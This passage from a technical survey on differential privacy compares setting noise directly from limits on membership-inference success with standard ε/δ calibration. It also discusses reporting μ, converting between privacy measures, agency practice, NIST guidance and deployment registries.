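The true positive rate can never rise when the false positive rate falls, so the 5% limit also covers every attack with fewer false positives. However, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the directly calibrated mechanism allows a true positive rate of 0.80%, while the standard ε and δ would allow 0.50%. At 0.01%, the figures are 0.12% and 0.05%. Both false positive rates are well inside the region that matters most, so Kulynych and colleagues' conclusion that this target avoids extra risk there is too strong.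 The organisation should therefore set the limit at the lowest false positive rate it is worried about.

For a single Gaussian release, any of these limits fixes μ and therefore the whole trade-off curve. The mechanism in this example has an advantage of 27%, so a 27% limit on advantage would have produced the same noise. An organisation that prefers to limit advantage can still check how often attacks succeed at low false positive rates before it accepts the result. If it has several limits, it can calculate μ for each and use the smallest, which meets them all.

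The same formula handles other targets:

- **Precision.** Suppose the attacker starts from even odds, and the hospital wants "in" guesses to be right at most 80% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The true positive rate can then be at most four times the false positive rate, or 0.4%. This gives μ = 0.44 and σ = 2.28Δ.
- **Inferring an attribute.** Here the attacker's baseline takes the place of the false positive rate. To keep a guess that is right 10% of the time from becoming right more than 15% of the time, the hospital needs μ = 0.245 and σ = 4.08Δ.

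With attribute inference, the limit can fail if the assumed baseline is too low. If the hospital allows the same five-point gain but assumes a baseline of 1%, the formula gives μ = 0.77. Against an attacker whose real baseline is 10%, that mechanism allows a success rate of 31%, a gain of about 20 points.

### Experiments with the safer target

Kulynych and colleagues tested this target in the same simulated training run, with limits of 10% to 50% on the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Direct calibration needed as little as half the noise of the standard route. Finding σ for the 10,000 steps took about a minute on an ordinary desktop computer.

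The researchers then measured how less noise affects accuracy. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, training one model at each of five noise levels with three passes over 67,348 sentences. They calculated each model's limit on true positives in both ways, then compared the accuracy of models with the same calculated limit. In one comparison, direct calibration raised accuracy by 18.3 percentage points.

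The size of that gain depends as much on the model as on the calibration. The five noise levels ranged only from σ = 0.57 to σ = 0.75, so the gain came from cutting the noise by at most 24%, and accuracy must have changed very sharply within this range. The test set had 872 sentences, enough that sampling error in the test can't explain an 18-point gap. But the researchers trained with only one random seed per setting, so we don't know how much the result would vary between training runs.

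The same paper reports higher accuracy for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and lower error for a much simpler release, a table of how many people in a set of US census records had each of 16 levels of education. The target was a true positive rate of at most 25% at a false positive rate of 10%. Over 100 simulated releases, direct calibration cut the average total error from about three people to about one. The closed form accounts for most of this reduction, since it gives σ = 1.65Δ, while the standard route at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives 4.04Δ.

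### Applications since 2024

In 2025, Kulynych and colleagues extended direct calibration to attacks that reconstruct training records. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same film-review task and limited the attacker's gain over any baseline to 15 percentage points, equivalent to a 15% limit on membership advantage. Direct calibration needed about 20% less noise and raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

The saving in noise is smaller than in the 2024 simulations partly because the comparison is fairer. The older method in this experiment used Rényi differential privacy, which keeps more information about the noise than a single pair of ε and δ. The accuracies also help explain the large gains in both papers. With two possible labels, blind guessing scores about 50%, so the model at 52% had learned almost nothing, and a small reduction in noise was enough to make training work.

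Models that already train well gain less. In October 2026, Ertan and van Dijk set the noise for four models from a 10% limit on advantage. They used random allocation, a form of DP-SGD in which each pass over the data uses every record once, at a randomly chosen step. For M steps per pass, E passes and a limit η of at most 50%, they prove that it is enough to set

σ = 1/√(ln(1 + M((1 + 4η²)^(1/E) − 1))).

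With 100 steps per pass, 10 passes and a 10% limit, the formula gives σ = 1.74, in multiples of the clipping length. It takes about a microsecond to evaluate, but in the paper's training settings it gives 15% to 25% more noise than necessary, which holds the true advantage to about 7.9%. A numerical search finds the exact σ in about ten seconds, and a further calculation of one to eleven minutes proves that this σ meets the limit.

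Using the exact σ instead of the one from the formula raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. With the exact σ, RoBERTa, a newer language model, reached 87.5% accuracy on the film-review task, so a classifier can still be useful under a 10% limit on advantage. The exact σ gave an ε between 0.94 and 1.02 at δ = 10⁻⁵, whereas the standard route would have required ε = 0.20.

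Direct calibration has also been applied to synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones. In *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) adapted a leading method called AIM. In each round, AIM uses the exponential mechanism to pick a table of counts that its current model reproduces badly, then measures that table with Gaussian noise. It stops when it has used up its privacy budget.

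Two features of AIM make an exact calculation difficult. It chooses how much noise to add in response to earlier results, which rules out the usual method of adding up privacy losses. It also mixes two kinds of mechanism. Ganev and colleagues solve both problems by tracking μ². The rule that the squares of μ add up still holds when the noise depends on earlier results, provided that the total stays within a budget fixed in advance. For the exponential mechanism, they prove a limit on μ in terms of its own parameter ν:

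μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^(ν/2) + 1)).

The total μ is an upper limit for the whole algorithm, so an organisation can convert a limit on advantage into a budget for μ² and run the algorithm until that budget is used up. On Adult, a standard set of census records, direct calibration improved the usefulness of the synthetic data by 51% at the same limit on advantage. Better accounting contributed little of this, because when Ganev and colleagues kept ε and δ fixed, their version of AIM had only 3% less error than the original, averaged over four datasets. Most of the improvement seems to come from skipping the generic bound, which allows less noise to be added.

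Many releases combine several such algorithms, so a single limit has to determine several amounts of noise. Ganev and colleagues propose a procedure called MixCal for this:

1. Decide what share of a provisional budget each component gets, such as 10% for preparing the data and 90% for generating the synthetic records.
2. Set each component's noise from its share, using any convenient approximation.
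3. Calculate the privacy of the whole combination with an accurate accountant.
4. Raise or lower the provisional budget and repeat until the combination just meets the target.

The approximation in step 2 can affect how useful the release is, but it cannot break the guarantee, which depends only on step 3.

### No margin for mistakes

When noise is calibrated directly to a limit on attack success, the best attack reaches that limit. Ertan and van Dijk demonstrate this with a simple linear model for which they know the best attack. They trained it with the exact σ for a 10% advantage, which limits the attacker's accuracy to 55%. Over 300 trials, the attack was right 55.2% of the time, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

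Standard calibration leaves an unplanned safety margin. Suppose one patient can change the hospital's count by twice the Δ that its software assumes. With standard calibration to a 10% limit, the actual advantage would rise from 2.5% to 4.9%, which is still within the limit, whereas with direct calibration it would rise from 10% to 20%. An organisation that wants protection against such errors can use direct calibration with a stricter limit. With a 5% limit, for example, the same error would raise the advantage to 10%, and the noise would still be half of what standard calibration requires for a 10% limit.

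## Which number to report and who sets the limit

An organisation that has chosen its noise level to meet a limit on attack success still has to tell outsiders how private the release is. If it publishes only ε and δ, outsiders can calculate the generic bound but not the exact advantage. Gomez and colleagues propose in a position paper accepted for SaTML 2026 that organisations publish μ instead.

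### The argument for μ

Accountants can calculate the whole trade-off curve of DP-SGD, but Gomez and colleagues think it impractical to report whole curves, so they look for the best short substitute:

1. A guarantee should fit in one or two numbers, and one of them should work as a budget that grows as releases accumulate.
2. A lower budget should mean more privacy. ε fails this test when two guarantees use different values of δ, which is how a mechanism with ε = 8 can be more private than one with ε = 6.
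3. The numbers should describe common mechanisms accurately, even if they describe some others badly.
4. Of the usual short summaries, only μ meets all these conditions for DP-SGD and for combinations of Gaussian releases.

The fourth premise depends on calculation. Gomez and colleagues test it with regret, their measure of the gap between the mechanism's own curve and the reported one. They compare a Laplace mechanism with ε = 1 and the CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8:

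| What the organisation reports | Regret, Laplace (percentage points) | Regret, DP-SGD (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ε and δ | 3.4 | 21.7 |
| ρ, the census parameter | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| μ | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| The whole curve | 0 | 0 |

For the classifier, μ gives the membership-inference risk almost exactly. Even for Laplace noise, it is nearly as accurate as ε. On its own, ρ gives a loose bound because the bound must hold for every mechanism with that ρ.

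A second problem with the paper's table listing μ = 1.3 for this classifier is that it puts models with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ in the same column as models with ε = 8 at δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷. For Gaussian noise, these two pairs correspond to different values of μ, about 1.67 and 1.5 respectively.

### Finding the smallest valid μ

A reported μ is valid if its Gaussian curve never lies above the mechanism's own curve. Accountants produce curves made of straight segments, so an analyst can find the smallest valid μ from the corners:

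1. At each corner, calculate the μ of the Gaussian curve that passes through it, which is Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).
2. Take the largest of these values. The Gaussian curve with that μ is on or below every corner.
3. No check is needed between corners. A Gaussian curve sags below any straight line joining two of its points, so it stays below the segments too.

A small example is a randomised response mechanism that tells the truth three times out of four and is used to give two answers. Its trade-off curve has a corner where the false positive rate is 1/16 and the false negative rate is 7/16, and another with the two rates swapped. Both corners give μ = 1.53 + 0.16 = 1.69, which corresponds to an advantage of 60%. The true advantage is 50%, so μ overstates it by about 10 points. This is about twice the regret of 5.1 points, the most that Gomez and colleagues' theorem allows.

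They suggest treating μ as a complete description when the regret is below 0.01, which limits the overstatement to two percentage points. Their rule of thumb for DP-SGD (σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps) comes from calculations for 400, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. In those calculations, more steps and more noise always improved the fit, but a higher sampling rate could improve or worsen it.

A regret of one percentage point could still mean a large relative error at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where the true positive rate may be only 1% or 2%. Gomez and colleagues plotted several examples on logarithmic scales and found that the curves also stayed close at low false positive rates. A valid μ can overstate the risk but never understate it.

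### Poor fits and objections

An analyst who knows only one pair of ε and δ, with δ above 0, cannot report a finite μ, because the mechanism might be the leaking version of randomised response. Ordinary randomised response has a finite μ, but the Gaussian curve for that μ fits it poorly. At ε = 1 the smallest valid μ is 1.23, which gives the correct advantage of 46%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, that μ would allow a true positive rate of 3.2%, whereas the mechanism allows only 0.27%. For some other methods, such as "report noisy max", which adds noise to several scores and publishes only the winner, no general curve is known. When μ fits badly or doesn't exist, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing ε at a fixed δ together with the tightest guarantee available, such as ρ or a table of points on the curve.

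The smallest valid μ comes from the accountant's curve for the actual number of steps, so its μ-GDP guarantee doesn't depend on the limit of infinitely many steps. Some readers objected that μ-GDP holds only in that limit, which is true of the central-limit approximation in early papers.

Others have objected that μ with a regret is just another two-parameter guarantee, like ε with δ. Gomez and colleagues reply that ε means little without δ, whereas μ is a valid limit whatever the regret, so values of μ are comparable across all mechanisms. The guarantees are comparable, but when μ fits a mechanism poorly, it can still give a misleading comparison of the mechanisms themselves. The smallest valid μ for a Laplace count with ε = 1 is 1.03, which ranks it as slightly less private than a Gaussian count with μ = 1. But at a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker finds less than a third as many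 members from the Laplace count as from the Gaussian count.

### Converting a limit on ε into a limit on μ

Existing advice about acceptable risk mostly concerns ε, so a regulator who adopts μ needs to convert from ε. As a rough guide for a Gaussian mechanism with a published ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, Gomez and colleagues match ε values of 2, 4 and 10 to μ values of about 0.5, 1 and 2.

Kulynych and Honkela consider a harder case, in which the existing limit is an ε with δ = 0. No Gaussian mechanism satisfies such a limit, so they choose a measure of attack success and find the μ that permits as much as ε does. If the measure is the ratio TPR/FPR at a low false positive rate, the conversion is

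μ = Φ⁻¹(e^ε · FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate may reach 0.27%, so μ = −2.78 + 3.09 = 0.31. The table shows other choices for ε = 1, with a first row for matching advantage, which Kulynych and Honkela do not use:

| What the conversion keeps the same at ε = 1 | μ | Exact advantage at that μ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest advantage | 1.23 | 46% |
| TPR/FPR at a false positive rate of 1% | 0.40 | 16% |
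| TPR/FPR at a false positive rate of 0.001% | 0.23 | 9% |
| Precision when the attack finds 1% of members | 0.35 | 14% |
| Precision when the attack finds 0.001% of members | 0.22 | 9% |

Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, and μ = ε/3 where low-probability events can be ignored. At ε = 1 these rules limit the advantage to 8% and 13%.

Limits on attacks at low false positive rates are much stricter than matching advantage because of the shape of the Gaussian curve. With μ = 1.23, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% gets a true positive rate 32 times as high. Under ε = 1, that ratio can never exceed 2.72. Keeping a Gaussian mechanism near 2.72 at such a low false positive rate takes far more noise, which also weakens the ordinary attacks that determine the advantage.

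The extra protection reduces accuracy. A hospital that used Laplace noise with ε = 1 for its count would add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. Under the ε/5 rule, it would switch to Gaussian noise with σ = 5. If the original ε came from a limit on advantage, the hospital has little reason to accept the extra noise and can instead calculate μ directly from that limit.

The tables behind the rules cover ε from 0.1 to 2, and even in that range ε/5 isn't always cautious. At ε = 2 it gives μ = 0.40, but a Gaussian mechanism needs μ of at most about 0.38 to satisfy ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁸.

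### Limiting what an adversary can learn

A limit can also start from a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, compare the attacker's odds that a person has the disease if the person took part in a study with the odds if the person did not. This odds ratio may be far from 1 before any release, because taking part can itself be informative. The method then works as follows:

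1. For every starting odds ratio, the agency decides the largest factor B by which the release may multiply it.
2. Each B gives a budget of ε = ½ ln B.
3. The agency uses the smallest of these budgets, so that it needn't guess what the attacker knows.

One example is a study of 1,095 people, about half of whom have Crohn's disease. About 0.125% of the population has the disease, so an attacker who knows this starts with an odds ratio of about 800. The illustrative policy allows a factor of 5 for this attacker, and ε can be 0.80. An attacker who doesn't know the disease's prevalence starts with a ratio of 1, where the policy allows only a factor of 2 and ε is 0.35. The agency uses 0.35 because it is the smallest value.

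Because of the study's design, knowing that someone took part raises their probability of having the disease from 0.125% to 50%. With ε = 0.35, a release can raise a known participant's probability further, to at most 67%. Learning that someone took part therefore reveals more about their disease status than the release can add. The same ε limits the membership advantage to 17%.

The ½ in the formula covers mechanisms for which changing a record from healthy to sick counts as removing one record and adding another. It is unnecessary when only the number of cases is released, because a healthy participant doesn't change that number. An ε of 0.69 would then meet the same limit with half as much Laplace noise, so knowing the mechanism helps with this kind of limit too.

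Pathiraja and Reiter's method requires δ = 0, so it doesn't apply to Gaussian noise, for which no finite factor bounds the change in the attacker's odds for every release. An agency could instead limit how often the odds change by more than the chosen factor. For the hospital's count with σ = 5, the odds change by more than a factor of 2 in about one release in 1,800, according to Sørensen and colleagues' formula. Pathiraja and Reiter's method also assumes that the attacker's beliefs about the other participants don't depend on the target, which would be false for members of the same household.

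### The case for keeping ε

Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that the hard part is judging privacy risk in context, and that any rigorous measure would face the same difficulty. Intuition about this risk is unreliable. For example, ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to identify 87.1% of respondents in the 1990 US Census. Whether a disclosure is harmful also depends on who receives it and on what terms, which no single score can include. Cyffers compares ε to a classifier's accuracy, which researchers find useful even though most people can't say what accuracy a task requires. Complaints about ε may also push organisations towards methods that seem easier to explain but guarantee nothing.

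Cyffers accepts tighter measures such as μ for internal calculations but would convert the result to ε and δ for publication so that everyone reports in the same format. On this view, a slightly loose conversion does little harm because ε matters mainly as an order of magnitude.

The loss can be large for attack success, as one of Cyffers's own examples shows. Suppose people report their favourite emoji from a list of 3,790 through randomised response with ε = ln 3 (about 1.1). The published answer is wrong 99.92% of the time, and an attacker who has narrowed the truth to two emojis has an advantage of about 0.05%. With the same ε and only two options on the list, the advantage is 50%. The generic bound is 50% in both cases.

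Cyffers converts μ to ε with the formula ε = μ√(2 ln(1/δ)), which gives 9.6 for μ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The exact value is 10.0, so reporting 9.6 would claim a guarantee that the mechanism doesn't meet.

Cyffers is more convincing in arguing that the scope of a guarantee deserves more scrutiny than its exact value. In federated learning, each participant can add noise before sending an update to a server. If 10,000 people take part, the same noise might give ε = 10 against a dishonest server but about 0.1 against someone who sees just the combined model. Apple's first deployment allowed a budget of ε = 16 per day, so the total soon became too large to guarantee much privacy. Reporting μ instead of ε would not fix either problem.

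### What statistical agencies need

National statistical agencies release many tables from the same data, often without knowing in advance which tables users will want. Bailie (2026), who wrote *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations* while at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, points out that every new table uses up more of the privacy budget. The budget covers only one part of the Five Safes, a framework for judging a release by its data, outputs, people, projects and settings. Medical records call for a smaller ε than harmless facts, and the choice of ε also depends on how much the users are trusted. Bailie argues that a public institution's budget must reflect public opinion about privacy and accuracy, and that the agency must revisit it as opinion changes.

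Bailie calls (ε, δ)-differential privacy "nonsensical" because it permits mechanisms that publish a few records in full. The objection doesn't apply to μ-GDP, since no finite μ permits such a mechanism.

An agency must also report which facts it treats as public. Suppose it surveys 1,500 people from a population of one million to estimate how many like potatoes. If the guarantee has to hold for every sample size, it must cover a sample of one, where a single answer could change the estimate by a million. With Laplace noise and ε = 1, the noise alone then gives a 90% margin of error of about 2.3 million. If the agency treats the sample size as public, one answer changes the estimate by at most 667, and the margin falls to about 1,535. Both releases have ε = 1, but the second guarantee applies only to comparisons between datasets of 1,500 people.

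### Official guidance, registries and labels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. It arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid and describes common pitfalls. NIST says the guidance is meant to help organisations think more consistently about claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody can be re-identified. In its slides on the 2023 draft, NIST stresses that evaluating a guarantee means considering all its aspects, not only ε.

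Neither that draft nor the international standard ISO/IEC 20889 explains how to choose a privacy budget, according to OpenDP, an open-source project led by a team at Harvard. The ISO standard defines only guarantees with δ = 0, but its list of methods includes the Gaussian mechanism, which cannot meet them.

Public registries are meant to fill this gap by showing what others have chosen. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed an "Epsilon Registry" in 2019. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for NIST to host one, based on an OpenDP registry that had over 30 entries in December 2025. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) explains that an earlier version listed basic attributes such as the privacy parameters, the deployment model and the privacy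 unit (whose data, or how much of it, the guarantee covers). The newer entries are cards that also record the mechanisms used, according to OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*.

Knowing the mechanism makes an exact calculation possible. For a single Gaussian release, a reader who knows the noise is Gaussian can work out μ from ε and δ, if the organisation calculated them exactly. For DP-SGD, the reader also needs the noise level, the sampling rate and method, and the number of steps. These details matter more because engineers already treat the few published values as benchmarks, as Altman and colleagues observe. A benchmark based on ε alone would mix results with different values of δ, mechanisms and privacy units.

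A privacy label, modelled on food nutrition labels, would put the main facts beside the data or inside an app. For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists in 2024 about what such a label should contain. Eight of the ten who rated ε for a general audience considered it important, and six of the eight who rated the privacy unit considered that important. All four who discussed the mechanism thought it unsuitable for the general public but important for technical readers, and most of those who included it on the label put it in a second, more detailed layer. With that layout, someone who read only the first layer could calculate the generic bound but not the exact advantage.

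The specialists disagreed on safe values. Several preferred an ε of at most 4, while one accepted values up to 20 for complex data. One suggested setting δ to 1/√n for n records, which is far too large. With 100,000 patients, this δ would permit a mechanism that publishes about 316 complete patient records each time it runs.

Only one of the 12 rated a description in terms of error rates, recommending it for technical readers and policymakers. Such a description suits the exact curve well. Dibia and colleagues report ranges in which a power (true positive rate) of 10% to 30% counts as strong protection. At a false positive rate of 5%, those limits correspond to μ of 0.36 and 1.12, or advantages of 14% and 42%.
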